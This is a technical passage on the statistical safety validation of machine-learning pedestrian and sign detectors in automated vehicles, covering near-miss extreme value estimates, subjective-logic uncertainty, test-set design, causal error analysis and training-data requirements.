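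The same rule works for distance. If human drivers have one collision every 3.85 million km, an automated vehicle has to drive three times that distance, about 11.6 million km, without a collision before its developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that it does at least as well. If it has one collision, the multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.7 and the required distance to about 18 million km. The developer has to decide before the test whether it can be extended after a collision, because extending it until the result is favorable makes the actual confidence lower than stated.

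A safe vehicle can also fail this test by chance. A vehicle that is twice as safe as the benchmark, with one collision in 7.7 million km, has only a 22 percent chance of completing the 11.6 million km without a collision. Even a vehicle ten times as safe as the benchmark would have a collision in about one attempt in four. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle is unsafe, although passing it supports the safety claim.

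The bound applies only to the conditions and the version that the developer tested. A clean record on motorways in summer is weak evidence of safety in towns in winter, and strictly speaking, a retrained model needs entirely new test data. Developers therefore try to reduce the amount of data they need, for instance by dividing the safety requirement between independent redundant channels or by learning from events less serious than a collision.

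### Near misses

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that uses the most extreme events on record to estimate the frequency of events too rare to have been observed. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in 1,000 years from a few decades of river levels. For vehicles, it can be used to estimate the frequency of crashes from near misses.

The developer first chooses a threat measure that rises as a collision gets closer. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026), which uses field data from Volvo cars, takes the Brake Threat Number. This is the braking a car needs to avoid a collision divided by the braking it can achieve, so above 1 braking alone cannot prevent the collision. The developer then sets a threshold u, collects all events above it, and fits a curve to how quickly they thin out. For a level x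 above the threshold, the usual formula is

rate of events above x = rate of events above u × (1 + ξ(x − u) ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here, σ describes how far events typically exceed the threshold, and ξ, the shape parameter, describes whether the curve's tail is short or long. If ξ is 0, the last factor becomes an exponential, e^(−(x − u)/σ). Setting x to 1 gives an estimate of how often braking can no longer prevent a collision.

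Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet records 1,000 events above a threshold of 0.5 in 250,000 km, and that σ is 0.05.

| Shape parameter ξ | Estimated distance between events above 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 million km |
| 0 | 5.5 million km |
| −0.05 | 262 million km |
| −0.1 | No such events |

In the last row, the fitted curve ends exactly at 1. A sample of 1,000 near misses typically leaves ξ uncertain by about 0.06 either way, so the data alone cannot rule out any of the first three rows. A real fit adjusts σ along with ξ, which narrows the range, but the estimate can still be off by a factor of ten. The estimate also depends on the choice of threshold. A low threshold includes ordinary driving, which is weak evidence about collisions, while a high one leaves too few events. The Volvo study selects the threshold by weighing several criteria.

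There is some evidence that the method works on real roads. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, by Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, used data from a 250,000 km field test, about a fiftieth of the distance in the zero-failure example. It compared the resulting estimates with crash statistics for rear-end collisions and found them reasonable. However, rear-end collisions are a favourable case because they are common and develop gradually. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, by the same authors, found that the choice of threat measure strongly affects the conclusions.

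The method is spreading to denser traffic. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues, who used near misses in automated vehicles' perception data to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

Betschinske and colleagues see only one significant threat to the method's validity, which is that its mathematical prerequisites may not hold. The near misses must be independent and arise under stable conditions, and the theory's curve must fit their tail. For an ML component, the most doubtful prerequisite is that collisions are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. Braking a little late produces near misses of every degree, so the curve can be extended to a collision. But if the detector never finds the pedestrian, the car does not brake at all, and the record of late braking doesn't show how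 often that happens. If the threat measure comes from the car's own sensors, a missed pedestrian may not even appear as a near miss. Extreme value theory is therefore much better for estimating collisions caused by tight following or late braking than for estimating complete detection failures, unless a separate reference sensor records the near misses.

### Doubts about the test data

A confidence interval measures only the uncertainty due to chance. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* distinguishes this from uncertainty about whether the evidence is valid and complete, and from the deeper uncertainty about whether anyone understands the operating environment well enough to state a probability.

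Labeling mistakes are one source of invalid evidence. People mark the objects in test images by hand, and their mistakes may affect some groups more than others. If an annotator overlooks a person in deep shadow, a detector can miss the same person without raising its measured error rate. Synthetic images have exact labels, but it is harder to show that they resemble the real surroundings.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, propose a way to combine such doubts with the test result. They use subjective logic, a form of probability calculation that keeps a separate account of what nobody knows. It describes a claim by an opinion with three parts that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. From r successes and s failures, the parts are

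belief = r ÷ (r + s + W), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + W), uncertainty = W ÷ (r + s + W)

W is a fixed weight, usually 2, that makes uncertainty large when there are few tests. The expected success rate is the belief plus the uncertainty multiplied by the base rate. The base rate is 0.5 by default, which treats success and failure as equally likely when there is no evidence. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. The developer can use this curve to find an interval for the success rate.

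A second opinion can express how far to trust the first. Herd and Burton chose a version called trust discounting, in which the developer multiplies the belief and disbelief from the test result by the belief that the test is trustworthy, then adds the amount removed from both to the uncertainty.

For example, a detector that must reach a recall of 98 percent passes 39,800 tests and fails 200, a recall of 99.5 percent. A check of 1,000 labels finds three wrong, so the belief that a label is right is 997 ÷ 1,002, or 0.995. An assessor then assigns a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01 to the claim that the test set represents use.

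| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Test results and label check | 0.98999 | 0.00497 | 0.00504 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Test results, label check and representativeness | 0.98009 | 0.00493 | 0.01499 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

The expected recall stays above the target in every row, but the lower end of the interval falls below it when the calculation includes the assessor's doubt about representativeness, so a cautious developer could not claim 98 percent recall.

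This verdict rests on inputs of very different quality. The test results and the label check are counts, though they support the calculation only if the cases are independent and the 1,000 labels are a random sample. The 0.99 is a judgement, and if the assessor had entered 0.999 instead, the lower end of the interval would be almost exactly 98 percent and the detector might pass. An assessor who sees such a result should first ask where that number comes from. Fleet records that show how the test set differs from use would be much better support for it than general confidence in the data collection.

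Most of the drop from 99.5 to 98.76 percent comes from a convention, the base rate of 0.5, which counts half the uncertainty as failures. With a base rate of 0.98, the expected recall would be 99.48 percent, although the lower end of the interval would stay below 98. The final uncertainty of 0.015 also corresponds to only about 131 tests, although 40,000 were run. With a doubt of 0.01 about representativeness, no number of additional tests of the same kind can raise that equivalent number above 198. It is right to discount the tests, since more images from the wrong distribution don't help, but nothing shows that the calculation discounts them by the right amount.

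A simpler calculation can check the effect of wrong labels. The label check found three wrong labels in 1,000, which would mean about 120 in the 40,000 tests. If all of them hid failures, there would be 320 failures instead of 200, and the recall would be 99.2 percent. If all of them made successes look like failures, there would be 80 failures, and the recall would be 99.8 percent. Because the label check was a small sample, the true share of wrong labels could be as high as 0.9 percent, but the recall would still be at least 98.6 percent. This calculation leads to the same conclusion as the table, that wrong labels alone do not rule out meeting the target, and it needs no convention about unknown cases. Neither calculation covers people whom the annotators never marked.

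Herd and Burton's example is a model that recognises traffic signs for a car that drives itself on motorways and must hand control back to the driver at roadworks. The model found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98 percent. They give a 95 percent interval of 95.6 to 99.1 percent for the test results alone and recommend using the lower end. But their formulas give a 95 percent interval of 96.2 to 98.9 percent, and the range they print is the 99 percent interval.

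They next reduce the recall to account for calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence scores match how often it is right. This lowers the cautious figure to 94 percent. The step is hard to justify, because any signs the model misses due to poor calibration are already counted among the ten. Calibration would matter if the developer planned to change the confidence cut-off after the test, or if a later check relied on the scores.

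Their last step, data coverage, matters far more. When they assumed that the data covered 99 percent of the relevant combinations of conditions, the lower end fell to 91 percent, and at 90 percent coverage it fell to 70 percent. Herd and Burton describe their distributions as a measure of "subjective trust" and say that empirical work is still needed to establish how well they reflect the real statistical uncertainty. Until somebody does that work, subjective logic is most useful for finding which doubt has the largest effect on the result. The interval it produces should not be the only support for a release decision.

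### Choosing the test cases

Burton asks for test inputs that are representative and can also reveal failures. These aims conflict within a single test set. Random recordings from ordinary use are representative, but most of them are easy, and a rare triggering condition may not appear. A collection of difficult cases reveals many failures, but its failure rate does not directly measure the failure rate in ordinary use. If the two are mixed, the measured rate depends mainly on how many difficult cases the developer added.

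The safest solution is to keep two test sets. The first is used to measure the failure rate and is a random sample of the conditions in which the system will operate, drawn from different places, seasons and times of day. The developer must keep it apart from the training data and must not use its failures to improve the model, because the model would then gradually adapt to the test and the measured rate would become too low. The second is a challenge set, in which the developer collects known triggering conditions and looks for new ones. The developer can use its failures to improve the model, but then needs fresh cases of the same kind to check whether the improvement worked.

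Burton (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, recommends combining coverage of the ODD with search-based testing, in which a program varies a simulated scene to find inputs that cause failures. Herd and Burton's example ODD has seven properties, including time of day (four values), road surface (five states) and rain (present or absent). Together they allow 960 combinations, some of them impossible. If the developer only requires each pair of values, such as night and ice, to occur at least once, there are 167 pairs to cover, and a single test scene covers 21 of them. Pairwise coverage is therefore practical, but it can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. It also doesn't show that each pair occurs as often in the test set as in use.

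Reweighting can combine the results from the two sets if the developer knows how common each condition is. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 pushes a bicycle. A random sample of 20,000 pedestrians would include about two of them, too few to measure a failure rate and probably too few to show anything unusual. A challenge set with 1,000 such people, of whom the component misses 300, gives a clear failure rate of 30 percent. Because they make up one in 10,000 pedestrians, this adds 30 misses per million pedestrians to the overall rate, six times the limit of five per million in the earlier example.

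The share must be accurate because an error in it changes the contribution by the same factor. If the true share of people with bicycles is three in 10,000, the contribution is 90 per million. For inputs found by a search program, the share is usually unknown, since the program picked them because they cause failures. The developer has to work out what the failing scenes have in common, estimate from field recordings how often that condition occurs, and then test a random selection of scenes with that condition. Using only the scenes the program found would greatly overstate the failure rate.

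When each condition's share of use is known, deliberate oversampling also makes the measurement more precise. In the day-and-night example, the best split of the 20,000 images is close to even, because night images are error-prone and make up a fifth of use. Using 10,000 images of each narrows the interval for the reweighted error rate from about 0.3–0.7 percent to about 0.41–0.55 percent. Without reweighting, the same set would give an error rate of 1.05 percent, more than twice the true rate.

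## Finding the causes of the errors

A developer may know that a detector misses 50 pedestrians in a million and still have no idea what to change. Causal analysis provides the missing step. The work goes in this order:

1. Collect the model's errors, along with comparable cases that it got right.
2. Rank the errors by the harm they could cause.
3. Group the errors that seem to belong together.
4. Propose a cause for each group.
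5. Test the proposed cause by changing that one factor while holding the rest fixed.
6. Assign a design-time measure, an operation-time measure or both.
7. Measure again on new data.

If the test in step 5 fails, the developer returns to step 4 with another proposal.

### Which errors to work on first

The developer can collect errors from the challenge set, test drives or recordings of normal use, but not from the test set reserved for measuring the failure rate. For each error, the developer stores the images, the correct answer, the model's output, the conditions at the time, and whether the component's own checks caught the error. Somebody should also check the label, since some apparent errors are annotation mistakes.

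To find the causes of a detector's errors, the developer also needs to keep the correct detections from the same recordings. Suppose 60 of 100 missed pedestrians appeared at night. If 60 percent of all pedestrians in the recordings also appeared at night, the detector does just as well in the dark as by day, even though most of the misses happened at night.

The ranking uses the same product of factors as the derivation of the target. The figures here are invented.

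| Group of errors | Errors per million pedestrians | Share that passes the checks | Probability that a failure causes a serious injury | Serious injuries per million pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant pedestrians, half hidden | 5,000 | 2% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| People pushing bicycles | 40 | 75% | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| People crouching in the road | 4 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The distant pedestrians make up 99 percent of the errors but only 2 percent of the expected injuries, so a team that ranked errors by count would start with them and improve safety very little. The estimates of harm will be rough, but they are good enough to rank groups that differ by a factor of 20 or 30. The estimates for bicycles and crouching people are too close to rank with confidence, so the developer should work on both. The final draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on classifying errors by their effect on safety,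 next to one on classes of root cause.

### Working forwards and backwards

Burton describes two directions of analysis and expects developers to use both. The inductive direction resembles failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a long-established method in which engineers list the ways a part could fail and work out the effects of each. For a trained model, they list possible insufficiencies, their causes and the safety goals they could violate. This can start before the model has made any errors. For example, a team that knows its data contain few wheelchair users can list that gap straight away.

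The deductive direction starts with a failure that happened during validation and works back to its cause. It can reveal problems nobody anticipated, for instance that the detector misses people who stand in front of one kind of advertising poster, whereas the inductive direction finds only problems the engineers can imagine. However, the deductive direction misses any problem that did not cause a failure in the tests.

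Burton's scheme loosely follows the bow-tie diagram, in which engineers draw an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers on both sides. The barriers on the left are design-time measures, and those on the right are operation-time measures. The analysis should also include what Burton calls exacerbating factors, which make a barrier weaker than it looks. For example, if hardly any images of a certain group of people exist, collecting more data is a weak barrier for that group.

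### Burton's table for a pedestrian detector

Burton illustrates the inductive direction with six rows from an analysis of a pedestrian detector. Each measure has a metric that is supposed to show how well the measure works.

| Row | Error | Insufficiency or cause | Design-time measure (metric) | Operation-time measure (metric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incorrect classification | Lack of generalisation | Balanced training set (coverage of a model of the ODD) | None |
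| 2 | Incorrect classification | Unreliable confidence values | Temperature scaling (remaining error rate, remaining accuracy rate) | None |
| 3 | False negatives | Lack of robustness to minor changes in the input | Adversarial training (robustness to adversarial and other disturbances) | Robustness certificates (certifiable strength of disturbance) |
| 4 | False negatives | Lack of generalisation | Balanced training set (coverage of a model of the ODD) | Comparison with sensor data (diagnostic coverage) |
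| 5 | False positives | Spurious correlations in the training data | Changes to the training set (conceptual disentanglement) | Checks (diagnostic coverage) |
| 6 | False positives | Lack of generalisation after a shift | None | Out-of-distribution detection (diagnostic coverage) |

In row 1, the detector gives an object the wrong label because it did not learn enough about objects of that kind. Burton traces this to under-specification and to a problem of "scalable oversight", a term from AI safety research for supervising a model on far more cases than people can check. The remedy is a balanced training set, measured by its coverage of the ODD. This metric describes only the data, so a developer could reach full coverage while the detector still mislabels people. To find out whether the remedy worked, the developer would have to count the wrong labels again.

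Row 2 concerns the calibration of the model's confidence scores. Temperature scaling, the design-time measure, corrects scores that are systematically too high or too low by dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant. This never changes which label gets the highest score, so it cannot fix a wrong label. It improves safety only if the system uses the scores during operation, for example by rejecting results below a cut-off, but Burton lists no operation-time measure in this row.

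The false negatives in row 3 occur when a small change, such as sensor noise, makes the detector miss a person. Adversarial training exposes the model to such changes beforehand. A robustness certificate is a proof that no disturbance below a certain size will change the output for a given input. However, the certified output can be wrong, so a detector that misses a pedestrian may continue to do so under every small disturbance.

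Rows 1 and 4 have the same insufficiency and the same training remedy, but row 4 also has an operation-time measure, which is a comparison with sensor data. This may be because radar can detect something in the road that the camera missed, but is much worse at distinguishing a person from a post. The comparison is therefore more useful for catching misses than wrong labels. Leaving the operation-time cell empty in row 1 may still be too pessimistic, because comparing the labels of the same object over successive images would catch some mistakes.

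In row 5, the detector has learned from a coincidence. If nearly every zebra crossing in the training images has someone on it, the model may detect people on empty crossings. Burton's metric for the training remedy is conceptual disentanglement, which concerns how well the model distinguishes between concepts, here the crossing and the person. Checks during use can filter out some of the remaining errors, such as a supposed pedestrian that moves in an impossible way.

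Row 6 has no design-time measure. The error comes from a shift, such as a change in the surroundings after training, and no one can collect images of something that doesn't exist yet. The component can only try to detect inputs that are unlike its training data. The cell is empty only for the current round, because once the new kind of scooter is on the streets, the developer can photograph it and retrain the model.

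A project's own table should give a reason for every empty cell. Otherwise, an assessor cannot tell whether no measure is possible or nobody looked for one. Columns for how often each triggering condition occurs, how much harm the error could do, and which test confirmed the cause would also help. Burton's table lists causes without such a test, which is acceptable for an illustration but not for an assurance argument.

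### Grouping errors by software

The deductive direction requires sorting the errors. Sorting thousands of images by eye is slow, and people tend to find the patterns they expect. Fahmy, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand developed tools that automate this for deep neural networks (DNNs), the type of model that most image-processing components use. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) presents their tool HUDD, which is based on the idea that errors with the same cause involve the same neurons.

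For each image that led to an error, HUDD calculates heatmaps, which are tables of how much each neuron in a layer of the network contributed to the output. It starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges the groups with the most similar heatmaps. It does this separately for each layer and rescales the values to compare the results between layers. An engineer looks at the images in each final group and works out what they have in common. HUDD also searches a pool of unlabelled images for those closest to the groups, and the developer retrains the network with them.

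*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) treats each group as a usage scenario in which the network is likely to fail. Engineers then judge how likely the scenario is, how it would affect safety and which countermeasures are possible. A developer who uses such a tool therefore groups the errors before doing most of the ranking. A rough ranking beforehand is still worthwhile, because it keeps thousands of harmless errors from dominating the groups.

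HUDD needs access to the network's internals. SAFE, from the same line of research, is a black-box tool that groups images by features extracted from them. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022) compares the two tools on the causes they help engineers identify, the accuracy after retraining, and the time and memory they use. A black-box tool suits a manufacturer who buys a model and can't inspect it. Its weakness is that the network may fail on similar-looking images for different internal reasons.

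In *HUDD* (2022), Fahmy, Pastore and Briand report that their tool identified all the distinct root causes of errors in DNNs from the automotive domain, and that retraining the DNNs with it improved accuracy more than existing approaches did. The developers ran these evaluations themselves. The first result is also hard to transfer to a real project, because nobody can confirm that a tool found every root cause unless the causes are already known.

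A simulator makes such a check possible. An experimenter can train a detector without any images of crouching people or wet roads, generate test scenes with recorded settings, and see whether the tool produces one group of errors for each gap in the training data. The share of a group's errors that have the suspected feature is informative only when compared with the share among all errors. If 60 percent of a group's errors involve crouching people, the result is informative when 5 percent of all errors do, but much less so when 55 percent do.

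The retraining also needs a control, since almost any additional data may improve a model. A fair experiment retrains one copy of the model with images related to the error groups and another with an equal number of random images, repeats this several times, and tests all the copies on fresh images. For safety, the experiment should compare the number of harmful misses, because average accuracy can rise through better detection of distant pedestrians who were never in danger.

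Successful retraining supports the grouping, but it doesn't show that the engineer understood the cause. Suppose a group contains people in dark clothing at night, and the engineer labels it "night". HUDD selects new images by their relation to the group, not by the engineer's label, so many of them will show dark clothing and the retrained detector may improve. But if the engineer instead relies on the label and restricts the car to daytime use, the detector will still miss people in dark clothing in front of dark hedges.

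Heatmaps, like all methods that explain a network from the inside, may not reveal what really caused the network's output. When a detector misses a woman with a bicycle, a strong signal around the frame could mean that the frame caused the error, or only that this part of the image has a lot of contrast. Burton partly accepts this objection, noting that such introspective measures may not directly measure properties that lead to errors but can complement other analyses. Heatmaps are therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses to test. If the frame caused the error, removing it from the picture should make the woman detectable. If she is still not detected, the hypothesis was wrong.

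### Is it the darkness or the rain?

A factor that often accompanies errors need not cause them. Suppose that rain brings both darkness and reflections from the wet road, and that only the reflections make the detector miss people. The misses among 10,000 pedestrians might then look like this:

| | Dry | Rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 150 of 1,500 (10%) | 170 of 2,500 (6.8%) |
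| Bright | 140 of 7,000 (2%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 190 of 7,500 (2.5%) |

In the last column, which gives the totals, the detector misses people almost three times as often in the dark, because most of the dark images were taken in rain. The miss rate is 2 percent in dry weather and 10 percent in rain, in both dark and bright images, so darkness has no effect of its own here. A developer who saw only the totals might mistakenly brighten the images or collect more night scenes. Statisticians call a common cause such as the rain a confounder.

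Comparing like with like rules out darkness as the cause but doesn't show that reflections are to blame, because rain also brings umbrellas, hoods and drops on the lens. To separate these effects, the developer has to change one and keep everything else the same, which is easiest in a simulator. Suppose the simulator renders each of 1,000 rainy scenes with and without reflections, and the detector misses a person in 100 scenes with reflections and in 22 without. In 16 scenes it misses the person both times, in 84 only with reflections, and in 6 only without. If reflections made no difference, the 90 scenes with a changed result would split about evenly. The developer then brightens the original scenes, and 20 results change, 11 for the better and 9 for the worse, which is what one would expect from chance.

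The test has to include scenes where the detector originally succeeded. Many misses are borderline, so almost any change to the image will turn some of them into detections. A developer who tests only the misses will see an improvement from removing the reflections, brightening the image and possibly shifting it by a few pixels, and will conclude that each change removed a cause of the misses.

Simulated reflections may lack whatever causes the detector's errors on a real road. A small test-track trial can check this by having the same people walk the same route, first on a dry surface and then on a wet one. Even well-run tests that change one factor at a time will miss a cause that needs two factors together, such as a dark coat in front of a wet road. For the most harmful groups of errors, changing the most likely factors in pairs is also worthwhile.

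### When the correlation points the wrong way

An experiment isn't always possible, because engineers can't control conditions such as snow. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) explains how to calculate the result of such an experiment from ordinary recordings. A Bayesian network is a diagram of conditions joined by arrows. Each condition has a table of its probabilities given the conditions that point to it. In a causal Bayesian network, every arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

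Their example has three variables: the weather, the luminance (how much light an object gives off towards the camera), and whether the camera detects the object. Weather affects luminance and also affects detection directly. It is sunny 60 percent of the time, rainy 30 percent and snowy 10 percent. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real system.

The question "how often does the detector miss objects that happen to be bright?" has the answer

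P(miss | L = high) = sum over w of P(miss | L = high, W = w) × P(W = w | L = high)

where L is the luminance, W the weather and w one kind of weather. The developer needs the answer to a different question, how often the detector would miss objects if somebody made all of them bright:

P(miss | do(L = high)) = sum over w of P(miss | L = high, W = w) × P(W = w)

The notation do(...) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention. The two formulas differ only in the last factor. Of the bright objects, 82.5 percent appear in sunshine, so the first formula gives sunshine a weight of 82.5 percent. Making an object bright doesn't change the weather, so the second formula keeps the ordinary 60 percent. The probabilities in the example lead to these miss rates:

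| Luminance | Misses among objects that happen to have it | Misses if every object had it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.85% |

The observed rates suggest that brighter images are better, but under intervention high luminance has the worst rate of the three levels and medium the best. Gansch and colleagues then add a step that adjusts image brightness before detection. The overall miss rate rises from 5.5 to 5.66 percent when they design this step from the observed rates, so that it favours bright images, and falls to 5.39 percent when they design it from the rates under intervention, so that it shifts images towards medium brightness.

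The improvement is tiny because the detector would still miss 5.1 percent of objects even if they all had medium luminance. The miss rate is 3.8 percent in sunshine and more than 10 percent in snow, and most of that difference has causes other than luminance. The developer would gain more by finding out how else snow affects the image. The example also assumes that brightening an image in software has the same effect as more light on the scene. A real camera may fail to record some detail in low light, and brightening the image would not restore it, so a developer would have to test this assumption separately.

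### Ranking causes in a larger model

A fault tree is the usual diagram for tracing a failure back to its causes. Engineers put the failure at the top and connect it to lower-level events through AND gates (all the events must occur) or OR gates (one is enough). The standard calculation of the failure's probability assumes that the events at the bottom are independent. In traffic they often aren't. For example, pedestrians and vehicles are more likely to be hidden behind one another when traffic is dense.

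Gansch and colleagues compare a fault tree with a causal network for a hypothetical perception system with two sensors. When the system misses an object, both sensors have almost always missed it. Sensor 1 has trouble with small or hidden objects, and Sensor 2 has trouble with dense traffic and distance. The network, unlike the tree, includes the influence of traffic density and object size on how much of an object is hidden.

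They define two measures of a condition's importance. The relative causal effect is the miss rate if the condition always had a given value, divided by the miss rate if it always had a harmless reference value:

relative causal effect = P(miss | do(X = x)) ÷ P(miss | do(X = reference))

This ignores how often the condition occurs. The interventional risk reduction worth takes frequency into account by dividing today's miss rate by the rate that would remain if the condition always had its reference value:

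interventional risk reduction worth = P(miss) ÷ P(miss | do(X = reference))

Risk reduction worth, an older measure that engineers use with fault trees, has the same form but uses the observed rates instead of an intervention.

| Condition | Relative causal effect of the worst value | Risk reduction worth, observed | Risk reduction worth, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 9.64 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
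| Distant object | 5.36 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Largely hidden object | 3.95 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| Small object | 2.66 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

The observed and interventional values differ only for hidden objects, the only condition in the table that has causes in the network. Objects in full view tend to be large and to appear in light traffic, which also makes them easier to detect. Hidden objects deserve attention before distant ones according to the observed values, but after them according to the interventional values.

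The fault tree performs worse. It predicts that removing dense traffic would eliminate all misses, whereas the causal network, with traffic also classed as either dense or not dense, predicts that misses would fall by a factor of about 3.6. A developer who relied on the fault tree might restrict the vehicle to quiet roads and expect the detector to miss nothing.

The network also shows where to intervene. Dense traffic affects Sensor 1 by hiding objects and Sensor 2 directly. About 82 percent of its effect comes through Sensor 2 alone, only 2 percent through Sensor 1 alone, and the rest through both together. Improving how Sensor 1 handles hidden objects would therefore do little to reduce the problems dense traffic causes. Combinations of conditions can be much worse than single ones. If traffic were always dense and objects always largely hidden, the system would miss 32 times as many objects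 as it would in light traffic with nothing hidden.

All this depends on the arrows in the diagram being right. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the diagram and to take the probabilities from data, because data alone don't reveal the direction of an arrow and people estimate probabilities badly. Koopmann et al. (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, also stress that conditional probabilities alone are not enough to infer causal effects. If the experts had left the weather out of the luminance example, the calculation would have favoured brighter images, with no sign that anything was wrong. A developer should therefore run experiments to test the arrows behind the most expensive decisions. Gansch and colleagues say that their approach still needs validation with data from a real system.

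*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou et al., 2026) extends the idea from ranking causes to deriving requirements. In a structural causal model, an equation or rule determines each quantity from its direct causes and chance. Zou et al. combine these dependencies with probabilities and logical constraints to describe, in a form that software can check, the conditions under which a system can operate safely. They illustrate the approach with hazard analysis and safety requirements for automated driving, and also intend it as a basis for monitoring during use.

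Such a model is attractive because it can connect the causes of an error with the causes of harm. Rain makes a miss more likely through reflections, and it makes the same miss more dangerous because a wet road lengthens the braking distance. In the day-and-night example, multiplying average factors left out this kind of connection and understated the injuries by a factor of more than four. A model with rain as a common cause of both would include the connection. It is still an open question whether a team can build such a model for a whole city, with causal arrows that are supported by testing, and an illustration with chosen examples cannot settle it.

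### From the cause to a measure and a new measurement

Once a test has confirmed the cause, the developer chooses where to address it. If the cause is a gap in the data that the developer can fill, adding training images is the natural choice. If the environment may change again or the images are impossible to get, the developer has to rely more on a check or a restriction during use. The entry in the analysis should name the condition, the measure and the result that would count as success. The developer should write down that result before seeing the new data.

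In the earlier example, people pushing bicycles contributed 30 misses per million pedestrians, against a limit of five for all pedestrians. Suppose retraining lowers the miss rate for this group from 30 to 6 percent on new images. Its contribution falls to six per million, which is still above the limit, so the developer continues the analysis and takes further action to reduce misses in this group. The developer also has to repeat the general measurement, since a model that has improved on bicycles may have become worse at something else.

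If the miss rate hardly changes after retraining, the proposed cause may have been wrong or the retraining too weak. Repeating the controlled test on the new model helps to tell which. If removing the bicycle from the picture still makes the person detectable, the retraining didn't remove the cause. If removing it no longer makes a difference, something else now causes the misses, and the developer needs to propose another cause.

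### Errors that nobody has seen yet

Even if a team explains its known errors well, the next one may come from a condition that no recording contains. Better statistics on the known conditions do not help to find such errors. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that when a machine acts on a learned model of its surroundings, calibrating the probabilities cannot recover a hazard that the model cannot represent. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* classes this as the deepest kind of uncertainty, which developers have to address largely through qualitative judgement.

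The objection holds for causal analysis on its own, which is the main reason to combine both directions. Listing possible insufficiencies, covering the operational design domain (ODD) systematically and searching in simulation can each expose a dangerous condition before it hurts anyone. They reduce the number of surprises, though nobody can say exactly by how much.

The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough figure for the share of future errors that will come from causes not yet found, if those causes are rare conditions within the environment the developer has sampled. It divides the number of causes that have appeared exactly once by the total number of errors. If a random sample contains 300 misses and 12 causes account for one miss each, about 12 in 300, or 4 percent, of future misses will come from causes not yet found. For a component that misses 50 pedestrians in a million, those causes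 would account for about two misses per million, a large part of a limit of five per million.

The estimate assumes that the errors are independent and that the analyst grouped them sensibly. Splitting the groups too finely creates more single cases, which raises the estimate. The estimate also applies only to the conditions that the sample came from. If the fleet moves from Munich to Mumbai, or a new type of vehicle appears on the road, the 4 percent no longer applies, and the developer has to collect errors again.

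## Reducing errors before release: design-time measures

A design-time measure should address the cause of error that the analysis has confirmed. For example, more images of bicycles won't help a model that is too simple to tell a bicycle frame from a railing, and a more powerful model won't learn a road sign that is missing from its training data. Burton lists four kinds of measure, which suit different causes.

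| Cause | Measure | Evidence that it worked | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data lack or misrepresent a condition | Stricter criteria for the data | Fewer errors in that condition on new, real images | The added images differ from what the camera will record |
| The type of model does not suit the task | A simpler or otherwise better-suited model | Low error rates on both the training data and new data | The model is too simple for rare cases |
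| The model overreacts to small changes, or its confidence scores are wrong | Changes to training, architecture or settings | Fewer errors on disturbed images, or scores that match how often the model is right | Performance on ordinary images falls |
| No practical change makes the model good enough in some condition | A narrower ODD | A lower failure rate over the encounters that remain | The vehicle does not notice that it has left the ODD |

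### Data for the stop-sign detector

Hawkins works through the data measures for the stop-sign detector, whose target is an mAP of 0.90. The requirements concern four properties:

- Relevance: the images represent what the vehicle's own camera will record, and the signs in them are signs found on UK roads.
- Accuracy: each hand-drawn box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it.
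- Balance: every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples.
- Completeness: there are samples for each viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

The available data were about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign. Hawkins accepts several substitutes to meet the requirements, but most of these would need further evidence in a real project.

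The vehicle's camera is different from the one that took the images. Hawkins considers this acceptable because the two perform comparably and have the same resolution. They could still differ in how they handle a low sun or a dark road. A developer could mount both on one car for a few days and compare the detector's results on the same signs.

The change of country is harder to justify. Hawkins removes the images of signs that don't apply in the UK, but the data still lacks UK signs that aren't used in Germany. The UK also drives on the left, so most signs appear on the other side of the image. Stop signs look much the same in both countries, so the problem is smaller for them. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* includes geographical differences among the points an argument about the data has to cover. Covering them here would require a test on UK roads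 with separate results for each sign.

Hawkins balances the dataset by merging the rare warning signs for different kinds of wildlife into one class and discarding some of the many speed-limit signs. Merging is harmless if the car responds to all wildlife signs in the same way. But the detector can perform well on average across the merged class while missing every sign of one kind, so the developer should still count misses for each original type of sign.

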